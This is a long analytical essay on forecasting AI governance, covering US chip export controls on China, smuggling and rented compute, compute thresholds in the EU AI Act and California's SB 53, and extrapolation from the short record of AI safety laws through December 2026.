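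Trump's suggestion points to a possible future in which Washington keeps the licence requirement until 2040 but approves each generation of chips a few years late. If chip performance doubled every two years, a three-year delay would leave China buying chips with about 35% of the best available performance. The H200 already has about 29% of the TPP of Nvidia's B300, a Blackwell chip. A yes-or-no question about whether exporters will need a licence would miss this gap, so a forecaster could also ask how far the best licensed chip will trail the best chip on sale.

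Events that base rates can't capture may also affect the timing of new rules. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November 2026 after reports of affairs, including one with a Chinese executive who US officials say had contact with a Chinese spy agency. BIS filed its new rule four days later. WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026) reports that Huang, whom Nvidia soon reinstated, denies that the relationship harmed national security. The National Law Review (2026) had called the rule "long-awaited", so the scandal may have hastened it but probably didn't cause it.

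### How much compute leaks or is for rent?

Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. Because smuggled chips keep working for years, even an accurate annual count would not show how many are in use.

Testimony has done little to narrow the range. In May 2025 Huang said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". Lawmakers questioned him in private for nearly 12 hours on 1 December 2026 and afterwards gave different accounts of his answers. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said Huang had acknowledged that some American chips had been diverted to China, though not specifically Nvidia's. The committee said he had refused to say whether he stood by his earlier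 denials, according to CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China*. Even a clear admission would not show whether smugglers were moving thousands of chips a year or hundreds of thousands.

There is no comparable estimate for rented compute. The National Law Review notes that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced US chips after Washington restricted sales to China. Those imports reflect the growth of rented compute, but they also served other customers. Licence applications by February 2027 may give BIS a better count, at least of the data centres that apply.

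The November rule leaves some ways to rent chips. A foreign data centre can provide access to 757 H100s without exceeding the limit, so 100 unlinked centres could legally provide about 75,700. Training one large model on them would be difficult, because chips in connected centres count together towards the limit. The chips would be more useful for running finished models or for many small experiments. The rule's text also doesn't cover data centres inside the United States, so it doesn't stop a Chinese company from renting chips there.

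Smuggling chips and renting them are partly substitutes. The *National Law Review* suggests that Chinese companies had less reason to divert chips while they could rent them, so limits on renting may increase smuggling. Suppose a limit on renting removed access to 100,000 H100s, and Chinese companies replaced 30,000 of them with smuggled chips and the equivalent of 20,000 with domestic ones. China's net loss would be the equivalent of 50,000 H100s, half of what the limit removed. A forecaster who projects smuggling and renting separately will overestimate the effect of restricting either one.

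### How much can China produce and withhold?

Public estimates of China's chip production also differ. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. That September, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading Ascend 910C chips in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output. Each 910C has about four-fifths of the TPP of an H100 on paper, so the planned output would equal about 470,000 H100s. That figure reflects Huawei's plan and doesn't measure how many chips it actually made.

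In November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China was "probably many years behind" in chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He gave no production figure, and he had an interest in presenting the controls as effective because he was a leading supporter of the November rule.

Chip counts can also mislead, because a chip needs high-bandwidth memory and working software. Chinese factories cannot buy ASML's most advanced lithography machines. Huawei can partly make up for weaker chips by connecting more of them, but this uses more electricity. A long-range projection should therefore track usable compute, with separate assumptions about factory output, performance per chip and how well large clusters work.

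China can also impose its own controls. It banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in electronics and other products, but later suspended the ban. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reported that the suspension was due to expire in late November 2026. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted with the new chip rule. Such threats could make Washington more likely to loosen its controls in a trade deal, but they could also persuade Congress that dependence on China is dangerous.

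### When would a tenfold gap close?

Suppose, purely for illustration, that one side has ten times as much compute as the other. If its compute grows by a rate g each year and the lagging side's grows by a faster rate h, a gap of size G closes after

ln G ÷ ln((1 + h)/(1 + g)) years

If the leader grows 40% a year and the lagging side grows 60%, a tenfold gap narrows to 8.75-fold in the first year (10 × 1.4/1.6). It closes in about 17 years (ln 10 ÷ ln(1.6/1.4), or 2.303 ÷ 0.134).

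| Leader's annual growth | Lagging side's annual growth | Years until a tenfold gap closes |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 50% | 33 |
| 40% | 60% | 17 |
| 40% | 80% | 9 |
| 40% | 40% | Never |

These rates are invented, but they show that small differences in growth matter more than most errors in measuring the present gap. With growth rates of 60% and 40%, the gap would close in about 12 years instead of 17 if it were really fivefold because of unnoticed smuggling and renting. Cutting the lagging side's growth from 60% to 50% would add 16 years to the original 17.

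Total compute is unlikely to grow at a constant rate, partly because its sources grow at different rates. Suppose 40% of the lagging side's compute comes from domestic chips and grows 80% a year, while the rest comes from foreign chips and grows 20% a year. Total compute then grows 44% in the first year. After five years, domestic chips supply about 84% of the total, which then grows 70% a year, even though neither source is growing faster than before. On these assumptions, smuggling and renting matter a great deal in the 2020s but very little by 2040, when domestic chips supply nearly all the compute.

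The controls could also end for political reasons. If the chance of that is 5% each year, they have a 63% chance of still existing after 9 years and a 42% chance after 17. A projection that holds them constant until the gap closes therefore describes only some of the possible futures.

### Do controls preserve a lead or speed up substitution?

*Key takeaways from Huang's congressional testimony* (Ozimek, 2026) reports Huang's argument that restricting US suppliers helps Huawei and other foreign companies develop competing technology and spread China's influence. He said in October 2025 that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to zero. His argument has some force, because Chinese companies that cannot buy Nvidia's chips give Huawei revenue and a reason to improve its software, though Nvidia would profit from looser controls. *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's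 access to AI chips*, an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes Chinese experts who likewise say that the November rule won't stop China's progress in AI.

Supporters of the controls reply that more customers can't make up for a lack of chipmaking equipment. If Chinese factories already produce as many advanced chips as their machines allow, banning Nvidia's chips will raise the price of Huawei's but won't increase their output much. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether demand or manufacturing capacity limits Chinese production. Long waiting lists for Huawei's chips would support the case for controls, while unsold chips would suggest that protection from Nvidia is giving Huawei customers it could not otherwise win.

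Both sides could be right over different periods. In the earlier example of a tenfold gap, the leader grows 40% a year. Without controls, the laggard would grow 60% a year. With controls, it would grow 50% a year for five years, then 80% once its new factories are ready.

| | Gap after 5 years | Gap after 10 years | Gap closes after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without controls | 5.1 | 2.6 | 17 years |
| With controls | 7.1 | 2.0 | 13 years |

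The controls preserve a larger lead for nearly eight years, then leave the leader worse off, so they would suit an official who cares mainly about the next five years but not one who cares about 2040. But the table is based on the assumption that the controls cause the faster growth after year five. China was already spending heavily on its chip industry before October 2022, so some of that growth would probably have happened anyway.

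Rising Chinese production alone is therefore weak evidence that controls speed up substitution. A better test would compare chips the US restricts with similar ones it doesn't. If Chinese suppliers gained market share much faster in restricted chips than in unrestricted ones after 2022, but not before, that would support Huang's argument. Similar gains in both groups would suggest that Chinese industrial policy was responsible. Sales of Huawei's chips in countries free to buy Nvidia's would also support his warning about influence abroad. The case for controls would be stronger if leading Chinese developers kept paying high prices for smuggled or rented US chips, and if Chinese chips fell further behind US ones.

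The January 2026 loosening is an early test of whether selling US chips to China slows its switch to domestic ones. Sales can do this only if Chinese companies buy the chips, and Bessent said in November that they had ordered few H200s because China was building its own supply. That would suggest that the loosening came too late to hold Huawei back. But Chinese companies may have had little need for the H200 while they could rent newer chips abroad. If orders rise in 2027 as the limits on remote access take effect, the rental explanation will look more likely, and China will look more dependent on US chips than its weak demand in 2026 suggested.

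## How long can a compute threshold do its job?

Chip controls limit how much compute a country can get, whereas safety laws use compute to decide which AI models create extra duties for their developers. The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP, and California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that this total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer can't stay under the threshold by splitting one training run into stages.

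Lawmakers want to identify potentially dangerous models early, ideally before training ends. Nobody can test a model before it exists, but its developer knows how many chips the training run will use and for how long. Models have also improved fairly predictably with more training compute. But Sastry and colleagues warn that compute-based rules can miss narrow models that have dangerous abilities despite needing little compute.

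A fixed compute threshold becomes both too broad and too narrow as technology improves. Bigger budgets and cheaper chips push more models above it, including many that are no longer remarkable. Better training methods also let developers build models with once-advanced abilities using less compute, so some capable models fall below it. Raising the threshold reduces the number of regulated models but exempts more of the capable ones, and lowering it does the reverse.

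### How many models will be above the line?

In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast the number of models above several compute thresholds up to 2028. They project the total stock of compute, allocate it to models of different sizes, and then count the models above each threshold.

Suppose, as a simplified example with invented numbers, that half of all training compute goes to models that each use 10% of the total, and the rest goes to smaller ones. The table shows what happens when total training compute grows from 10^27 to 10^28 FLOP while the shares stay the same.

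| Share of all training compute | Number of models | Size of each at first (FLOP) | Size of each after growth (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 10^26 | 10^27 |
| 30% | 30 | 10^25 | 10^26 |
| 20% | 200 | 10^24 | 10^25 |

At first, 35 models reach 10^25 FLOP, and after the growth all 235 do. But in both cases, 35 models have at least a tenth of the largest model's compute.

Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that 165 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a 90% interval of 103 to 306. For 10^26 FLOP, the median is 81 and the interval is 45 to 148. Both counts rise by a larger number each year, but the growth is slower than exponential.

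The forecasts for the end of 2026 are almost due. The next table compares them with the models that Epoch AI has identified.

| Threshold (FLOP) | Median forecast for end of 2026 | 90% interval | Publicly identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 77 | 51–119 | 33, plus 22 uncertain, by mid-2025 |
| 10^26 | 24 | 12–38 | 3 |
| 10^27 | 2 | 0–5 | None by July 2026 |

The comparison doesn't show whether the forecasts were right. Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP has no entries from after mid-2025, so it misses well over a year of releases. Its three models above 10^26 FLOP are xAI's Grok-3 and Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and Epoch AI calls its estimate for Claude Opus 4 speculative. Developers now publish fewer details about training, so the true number is probably larger. If it were only three, the forecast would be far too high.

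The record for the largest training run also suggests that information is missing. In July 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the compute used in the largest runs was growing about fivefold a year. Yet the largest run it knew of was still Grok 4, which xAI had released a year earlier, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. At fivefold growth, someone should have reached about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP by then. Either growth had slowed sharply or the biggest runs were no longer public.

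Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives similar numbers but starts from the largest training run instead of the total stock of compute. It assumes that investment in that run grows about threefold a year, computing speed per dollar 1.3-fold and the length of the run 1.13-fold. The run's training compute therefore grows about 4.4-fold a year (3 × 1.3 × 1.13), close to the historical 4.6-fold. The model then assumes that the sizes of other runs, relative to the largest, follow the pattern seen since 2010.

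The result is about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with 10 in a conservative scenario and 80 in an aggressive one. By 2030 the median is 235, with 61 in the conservative scenario and 528 in the aggressive one. Epoch AI's median reaches 80 models by 2028, roughly a year before Kumar and Manning's does.

Epoch AI also checked whether the world could supply enough electricity. The first version of its median scenario needed too much power in 2030, so it lowered the assumed cost of the largest cluster from about $300 billion to $200 billion. Even then, training would need about 50 gigawatts, half of what it expected all AI data centres to have.

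All these counts depend on how a model is defined. Epoch AI treats DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model, because R1 is a further-trained version of V3. A regulator who counted every such version separately would have many more models to supervise.

### Should the line move with the largest model?

Kumar and Manning expect about as many models above 10^26 FLOP at the end of 2028 as above 10^25 at the end of 2026. Raising a fixed threshold tenfold would therefore offset only about two years of growth in the number of models it covers. Repeating that increase every two years would put the threshold at 10^32 FLOP in 2040, although limits on power and chips would probably slow the growth long before then.

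A relative threshold avoids this problem. Kumar and Manning find that a threshold set at one tenth of the largest training run so far would cover a median of about 15 new models a year through 2028. A higher threshold would cover about 7 a year, and a lower one 21 or 22. Regulators could use estimates like these to plan their staffing.

But a relative threshold can release a model from regulation without making it any safer. Suppose the largest training run is 5 × 10^26 FLOP and the threshold is a tenth of that. A model trained with 10^26 FLOP is above the threshold. If the largest run grows fivefold a year, it passes 10^27 FLOP in about five months, and the same model is then below the threshold because a competitor trained a larger one. Regulators would also need to know the size of the largest run anywhere in the world, which a company might keep secret.

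A threshold set in dollars would allow more compute as computing got cheaper, but it would rise more slowly than the largest training runs have grown. SB 1047, an earlier California bill vetoed by the governor, covered models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train, according to a California State Assembly analysis. If cloud computing prices fell in line with Epoch AI's figure of a 1.3-fold yearly increase in speed per dollar, $100 million would buy about 14 times as much compute after ten years. The largest runs have been growing by that factor in less than two years.

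### How quickly does the compute behind an ability fall?

Algorithmic efficiency is how much ability developers get from a given amount of training compute. If the compute needed for a fixed ability falls by a factor of r each year, then an ability that takes C FLOP today will take

C ÷ r^t

after t years. At a threefold annual fall, what took 10^26 FLOP takes 10^26 ÷ 3^10, or about 1.7 × 10^21, after ten years. At sixfold, it takes about 1.7 × 10^18.

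Those two rates are only illustrations. Epoch AI reported in 2025 that existing estimates ranged from 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year. The table shows all four rates.

| Annual fall in compute needed | Time for a tenfold fall | Compute needed after ten years, starting from 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | 3.9 years | 2.8 × 10^23 |
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 1.7 × 10^21 |
| 5.3-fold | 1.4 years | 5.7 × 10^18 |
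| 6-fold | 1.3 years | 1.7 × 10^18 |

An ability that now takes 10^26 FLOP to train would therefore fall below the EU's threshold within one and a half to four years. California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP has the same problem. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, a developer who stayed just under that threshold in 2028 could match a model that would have taken almost 9 × 10^26 FLOP in 2026, more than the largest training run known as of July 2026.

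Over longer periods the published estimates stop being useful. The lowest and highest differ by a factor of about three after one year and about 49,000 after ten. One H100 chip running at 40% of its peak speed for 16-bit numbers would need about 8,000 years to perform 10^26 operations. Ten years of threefold annual gains would cut that to about 50 days on the same chip, and ten years of sixfold annual gains would cut it to 70 minutes.

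Nobody has enough evidence to choose between those futures. The estimates come from a short period of exceptional spending on AI research and may not apply to every ability. Some gains may also come from one-time discoveries. The trend can't continue indefinitely. After twenty years of sixfold annual gains, the same ability would take about 2.7 × 10^10 operations, which is less than one operation for each word in a trillion-word training text. An efficiency rate is reasonable for deciding when to review a threshold in the next few years, but a treaty or statute for 2050 shouldn't depend on it.

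### What training compute doesn't measure

Developers and users can also make a finished model more capable without training it further. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) call these improvements "non-model gains" in *Position*. Most of the paper's authors work at Google DeepMind, which would face many of the rules they discuss.

Inference gain comes from using more compute when a model answers a question, for example by letting it reason for longer or combining many attempts. One such technique let Qwen3-4B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, perform as well as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Gemini 3, generally the better model, on several benchmarks by generating 1.5 to 2.5 times as much text. The training compute of these models stayed the same.

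Systems gain comes from the tools and software around a model. Google's Big Sleep gave a language model a code browser and a debugger, and became the first such system to find a previously unknown software vulnerability. Outside groups have built similar systems. Once someone publishes a system's design, others can copy it cheaply, without paying for a new training run.

Asset gain comes from resources that the original developer doesn't have, such as classified data. Few organisations hold these resources, so asset gain matters less for a general threshold. But a government with secret data on software flaws could get a model to do things its developer never saw in testing.

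Non-model gains multiply the effect of better training methods. Suppose that a set of tools improves a model as much as five times more training compute would, and that better training methods cut the compute needed for a given level of performance to a third each year. After two years, a developer could match a model that now takes 10^26 FLOP to train with a forty-fifth of the compute (3² × 5), or about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, which is less than a quarter of the EU's threshold.

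Running AI agents also takes less computing power than it used to. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity to run them grew 4.6-fold in the year to late 2026, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing power could therefore support almost 1.8 times as much agent work as a year before.

Goemans and colleagues point out that better base models often benefit more from complicated tools, so the largest training runs may still produce the most dangerous systems. Because their evidence is a collection of striking examples, it can't establish how large the gains are on average, but it does show that a model's training compute sets no firm limit on what people can later do with it.

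### Can lawmakers keep a threshold up to date?

The simplest remedy is to review the threshold. Under the AI Act, the European Commission must amend it when necessary to reflect the state of the art (European Commission, *Article 51*). The Commission can also add thresholds and regulate models below the existing one because of their number of users, scalability or access to tools, according to its *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024).

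The power to update a threshold may go unused. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, July 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted to raise the threshold to ease the burden on local companies. Epoch AI's list includes two models above the threshold from the French company Mistral. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported a revision and a way for developers to argue that a model above the threshold should not count.

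*EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the Commission's priorities for the year included a review of the threshold, but that it had postponed work on other criteria for systemic risk. Two months later, the Commission had still not committed to a new number (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). In September 2026, the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu still had 10^25 FLOP. Forecasters should therefore expect updates to lag behind the technology, even when several governments want them and the regulator can make them without a new law.

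California's review clause is weaker. According to an analysis published by the California Legislature, the Department of Technology must advise lawmakers from 2027 on redefining the law's scope. The scope would change only if lawmakers acted on that advice.

Regulators could instead test what models can do. Tests measure danger more directly, and improvements in training efficiency don't make them obsolete. But developers can't run them until a model exists, and the results depend on how hard the testers try to bring out its abilities. Goemans and colleagues suggest asking what a person with given resources could get a model to do in a given time, though they doubt that developers can foresee every use. Tests also go out of date, as happened when models saturated FrontierMath's hardest tier.

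Another option is to regulate companies instead of models. SB 53 does this in part by requiring developers above its compute threshold to publish a detailed safety framework if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). Inflation lowers the real value of the revenue threshold by perhaps a few percent a year, while better algorithms weaken a compute threshold much faster. A revenue test also applies no matter how a company improves its systems. But cheaper training helps small developers most, and a revenue test exempts them.

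The European Commission's Joint Research Centre proposes measuring a model's "reach" as one of several criteria. This would help with harms such as bias, which grow with the number of people affected, but would do little about a model that a few skilled people use to attack computer networks.

### The case for a crude line

A compute threshold can be a useful first filter even if it measures risk poorly. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, fairly objects that compute thresholds may quickly become a poor proxy for risk and that they depart from technological neutrality, the principle that a law shouldn't depend on a particular technical method. But a developer can work out before training whether its model will exceed 10^26 FLOP, and an inspector can later check the answer against records of chips and running time. Disputes about whether a model is "dangerous" would take much longer to settle.

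A compute threshold is much harder to check without the developer's records. When Epoch AI estimates training compute from a model's test scores, its figures are wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, so it can't tell whether 22 models are above or below 10^25 FLOP. A regulator would need the power to demand records, and without it a compute threshold loses much of its advantage over ability tests.

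The harm from a badly set threshold depends on the duties attached to it. If developers of models above 10^26 FLOP only have to report them and publish safety plans, including 80 models instead of 20 is a tolerable mistake. Officials can use the reports to decide which models to test, and can use a separate power to designate some of the smaller models that the threshold misses. Errors would be much more serious if the same threshold triggered a ban or a licence requirement, because an outdated figure would either block harmless projects or leave dangerous ones unrestricted.

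## What can be extrapolated from the short record of AI safety law?

A compute threshold matters only while the law that contains it is in force. Such laws have existed for about three years, and lawmakers have already delayed, narrowed or replaced several of them.

### The record to December 2026

The table lists the main measures in order of adoption. "High-risk" is the EU's term for AI used in sensitive areas such as hiring and credit scoring, or as a safety part in products such as lifts.

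| Measure | Adopted | Original date of effect | Main change since adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| China: generative AI measures | July 2023 | August 2023 | None |
| US: Executive Order 14110 | October 2023 | October 2023 | Revoked January 2025 |
| Colorado: AI Act | May 2024 | February 2026 | Delayed to June 2026, then replaced in May 2026 |
| EU AI Act: bans | June 2024 | February 2025 | One ban added from December 2026 |
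| EU AI Act: general-purpose models | June 2024 | August 2025 | None |
| EU AI Act: high-risk uses | June 2024 | August 2026 | Moved to December 2027 |
| EU AI Act: high-risk products | June 2024 | August 2027 | Moved to August 2028 |
| China: labels on AI-generated content | March 2025 | September 2025 | None |
| California: SB 53 | September 2025 | January 2026 | None |
| US: executive order against state AI laws | December 2025 | December 2025 | None |
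| New York: RAISE Act | December 2025 | January 2027 | Narrowed March 2026 |
| Illinois: SB 315 | July 2026 | January 2027; framework and audits January 2028 | None |
| EU: amendment to the AI Act | July 2026 | July 2026 | None |
| China: rules on human-like AI services | 2026 | July 2026 | None |
| White House accord with six companies | September 2026 | Voluntary | None |
| US: FRONTIER Act | Not adopted | None | Under revision in November 2026 |

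The EU amendment delayed the high-risk duties, but it also banned systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the European AI Office can now carry out inspections and impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily turnover. The experts in the European Policy Delphi had ranked enforcement first, so by their ranking the amendment strengthened the law in an important respect.

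The three US state laws on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, are nearly identical in definitions and enforcement, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. All three require large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compared nine state bills, international codes and company proposals up to June 2026. The strictest bills failed, and more modest ones that resembled existing company practice became law. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and none of the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan revived that requirement.

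New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on condition that lawmakers amend it, as Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. The final version has lower penalties and replaces a test based on the cost of compute with a revenue threshold of $500 million. Lawmakers in California and New York considered mandatory outside audits and dropped them. Illinois adopted them, but the audits and the duty to have a safety framework start only in January 2028, a year after the state's disclosure and whistleblower rules.

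Congress has passed no law on frontier AI. Much of the federal effort has instead gone into preempting, or overriding, state law, but no preemption statute has passed either. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws and dropped it. That December, an order from President Trump created a task force to sue states. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House proposal from June 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Lori Trahan, a Democratic sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, now wants a federal "floor", which would override only state laws weaker than the federal one.

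The November 2026 midterms made a broad federal override of state AI laws less likely, but a strict federal law is still unlikely. Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. They need four Republicans to reach the 60 Senate votes required to get past a filibuster. To override a veto, if every member votes, they need 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) thinks the veto leaves room only for light rules. According to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*, gridlock is possible until the 2028 election, and rules on children's online safety and chip exports have the best odds of passing. These arguments depend on who is president, so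 they are no guide to federal law after January 2029.

China regulates one kind of service at a time. Its generative AI measures took effect about five weeks after the government issued them, whereas the EU gave companies two years to prepare for its first rules on high-risk AI. The White House accord has no legal force. Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

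### How much do start dates slip?

The EU postponed its requirements for high-risk uses of AI by 16 months and those for high-risk products by 12. The recitals to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attribute the delay to late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of the postponed requirements would have applied.

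Other start dates slipped by less. The EU gave its member states another 12 months to set up sandboxes, where companies can test AI under supervision, and gave providers of existing generative AI systems four more months to start marking the systems' output. Colorado delayed its law by five months. California delayed a separate law on AI transparency by seven months, according to National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law*.

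These six delays average about nine months, but that average leaves out laws that started on time. The EU's first bans, its duties on general-purpose models and its disclosure rules for deepfakes all started on schedule, as did a Texas law on AI and two California laws, SB 53 and one on companion chatbots. Counting those six as delays of zero halves the average to less than five months. Half of the twelve cases were delayed, but they aren't a random sample, so 50% is only a rough starting point for estimating the risk of delay.

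Knowing why a law was delayed helps a forecaster more than knowing the average delay. The EU duties that started on time mostly didn't need new technical standards, but the delayed high-risk duties did. A lawyer quoted in The Decoder's *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity is to just delay most* called the original August 2026 date for those duties practically impossible to meet. A forecaster could therefore have predicted the delay by checking whether the standards were ready. One who relied on the statute and gave a 95% chance that the duties would apply at the end of 2026 would get a Brier score of 0.90, where the worst possible is 1.

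The new dates may slip too. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to count on another extension, because lawmakers chose fixed dates that don't depend on when standards are published. But the original dates were also fixed. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the changes are mostly cosmetic and that the EU has only postponed the problem. If she is right, the pressures behind the first delay will return in 2027.

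Comparing a delay with the original waiting period is also useful. Counting from the AI Act's entry into force in August 2024, the wait for one set of high-risk duties grew from 24 months to 40, a factor of 1.67, and the wait for the other grew from 36 months to 48, a factor of 1.33. Illinois signed its law 18 months before its audits are due to begin. If that wait grew by the same factors, the audits would start between July 2028 and January 2029.

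A 16-month delay hardly matters in itself for a forecast about 2040, but it can have lasting effects. High-risk systems already on the EU market when the duties begin are largely exempt until their design changes significantly, and the exemption covers later units of the same model. A later start therefore exempts more systems, some for many years.

A delay also gives opponents more time to change the law. If a law has a 10% annual chance of being replaced, delaying it another 16 months adds a 13% risk that it never takes effect in its original form. Colorado's act lasted two years and never took effect. A forecaster who uses such laws to estimate how long AI rules last should record adoption and effective dates separately, because a law has hardly been tested before anyone has to obey it.

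### What do counts of laws measure?

The simplest way to extrapolate is to count laws and extend the trend. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* counted one state AI law in 2016, 49 in 2023 and 131 in 2024. Growth at the 2024 rate would have produced about 350 laws in 2025. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Babwah Brennen, 2026) reports a New York University count of 159 for that year. The two teams may define an AI law differently, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

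New York University counted 109 state AI laws enacted by 1 July 2026, compared with 121 a year earlier. If the count grows by the same proportion in the second half of 2026 as it did in the second half of 2025, the year will end with about 143. But Transparency Coalition's *84 New State AI Laws Signal Growing Momentum for Child Safety* (2026) reports 84 laws for almost the same six months. That is 25 fewer than New York University's count, a gap about twice as large as the drop from 2025, so a forecaster who switched sources could mistake a difference in definitions for a change in policy.

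A larger problem is that a count of laws doesn't measure how strict they are. Colorado's 2026 replacement and Illinois's audit law each add one to the count, although the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, complained that Colorado's removed many safety and testing requirements. Babwah Brennen describes a "near total collapse" of broad protection against algorithmic discrimination in 2026, while 14 new laws on companion chatbots kept the total high.

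The available datasets solve only part of this problem. The AI Index searches for laws that mention AI, and its state counts start in 2016, which gives nine annual figures up to 2024. AGORA, an archive CSET launched in 2024, covers mostly US documents, most of them from 2020 or later. It includes failed proposals as well as enacted laws, and annotators tag each document with the risks it addresses and the methods it uses, such as disclosure, testing or licensing. The tags can show a shift from licensing to disclosure, but not the size of a fine or whether a regulator has ever imposed one.

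CSIS's comparison by provision comes closer to measuring how strong the laws are. Each year, a forecaster could record whether each jurisdiction requires a published framework, incident reports, outside audits and a means of shutting models down, along with the maximum penalty and the regulator's budget. Illinois would score above California, and the final version of New York's bill would score lower than its first draft.

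### How do laws spread from state to state?

Political scientists study the spread of laws with event-history models. These work like the survival models used for international organisations, except that the event is the adoption of a law. A common version is

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = a + bx + cn

where p is the chance that a state without the law adopts it this year, x is a feature of the state, such as which party governs it, and n is the number of other states that already have the law. The coefficients b and c measure how much each one matters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a is −3.5, c is 0.5 and x is zero. A state's chance of adoption is then 2.9% a year when no other state has the law and 11.9% when three do.

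There is good evidence that states copy one another's AI bills. *Making Sense of AI Policy Using Computational Tools* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, 2026) compares the text of 1,804 state and federal bills from 2023 to April 2025. One model bill, written by a civil rights group as the basis for a bill in Congress, shared substantial language with 11 others. Shared wording shows where a text came from, but not whether copying made adoption more likely. Testing that with an event-history model requires many adoptions.

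Three states adopted frontier AI laws between January 2025 and early December 2026. The fifty states spent a combined 93 years without such a law in that period, so the adoption rate was about 3.2% per state per year. With only three adoptions, the 95% interval is wide, from 0.7% to 9.4%. The table shows how many of the other 47 states would adopt a law by the end of 2040 at each rate.

| Annual rate of adoption | Chance that a given state adopts by 2040 | Expected adopters among 47 states |
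|---|---|---|
| 0.7% | 9% | 4 |
| 3.2% | 37% | 17 |
| 9.4% | 75% | 35 |

Even this range assumes that every state has the same constant rate. Adding the governing party to the model would make the forecast worse. Democrats governed all three adopting states, so the data fit best when the effect of party is infinite, which would mean that no Republican state could ever adopt such a law. A single Republican state adopting one would overturn that estimate, and this may happen soon. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, plans to reintroduce a similar bill that he withdrew earlier in 2026. Democrats also won full control of six more state governments in November.

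The model also leaves out Congress. A full federal override would stop adoption, while strong federal minimum standards would give states less reason to pass their own laws. The number of adopting states also doesn't show how many developers must comply. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws already amount to a national standard, because developers of frontier models operate in those states and everywhere else. If so, a fourth state with the same law would change little.

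### How long does law take to follow harm?

Another approach uses the lag between a disaster and a law in older industries. In 1937 a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed about a hundred Americans, and Congress passed a new drug law about nine months later. In November 1961 a German company withdrew thalidomide, which had caused severe birth defects, and Congress passed the next major drug law 11 months later. Two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in June 1956, and the law creating the Federal Aviation Agency followed 26 months later.

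These lags average 15 months. If the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face were a comparable event, a federal law would follow around October 2027. Trump, whose administration has opposed binding AI safety mandates, will still be able to veto bills then.

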